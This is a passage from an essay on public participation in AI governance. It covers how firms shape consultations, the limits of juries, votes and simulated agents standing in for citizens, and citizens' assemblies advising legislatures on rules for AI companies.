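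Firms also set the agenda. A public exercise may ask how cautious a chatbot should be but not whether the company should release it or sell it to police forces. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes using juries and votes to keep AI models up to date with people's values, warns that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule affects whose values count. Without public scrutiny of those choices, the procedure could look democratic but produce unrepresentative results. The chair of the health board could decide the result by choosing the order of the votes, and a company that designs a consultation has more ways to do so.

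Even accurate simulated voices are a poor substitute for participants. If an agent perfectly predicted what a worshipper would say about the hill, the council would have good information, which is one of the things Bourke wants from deliberation. But the agent cannot boycott the meeting, remember ten earlier defeats or stand for election after the eleventh. If it accepts a fence around the summit, the worshipper has not agreed to anything. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human input, not replace it.

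Crowder's view that deliberation should supplement liberal institutions suggests a better place for these methods. A citizens' assembly, perhaps with AI systems to summarise thousands of comments, could advise a legislature on what to require of AI companies. The legislature could set limits that companies cannot waive, and courts could hear complaints from people who never signed up for the product. This would give the public more power than advising a company does. Inclusive democracy in Crowder's sense would also require the legislature to make rules that protect minorities. But the most widely used systems operate in many countries. If a company changes its model everywhere to satisfy one country's law, people elsewhere will get different answers because of an election they could not vote in.
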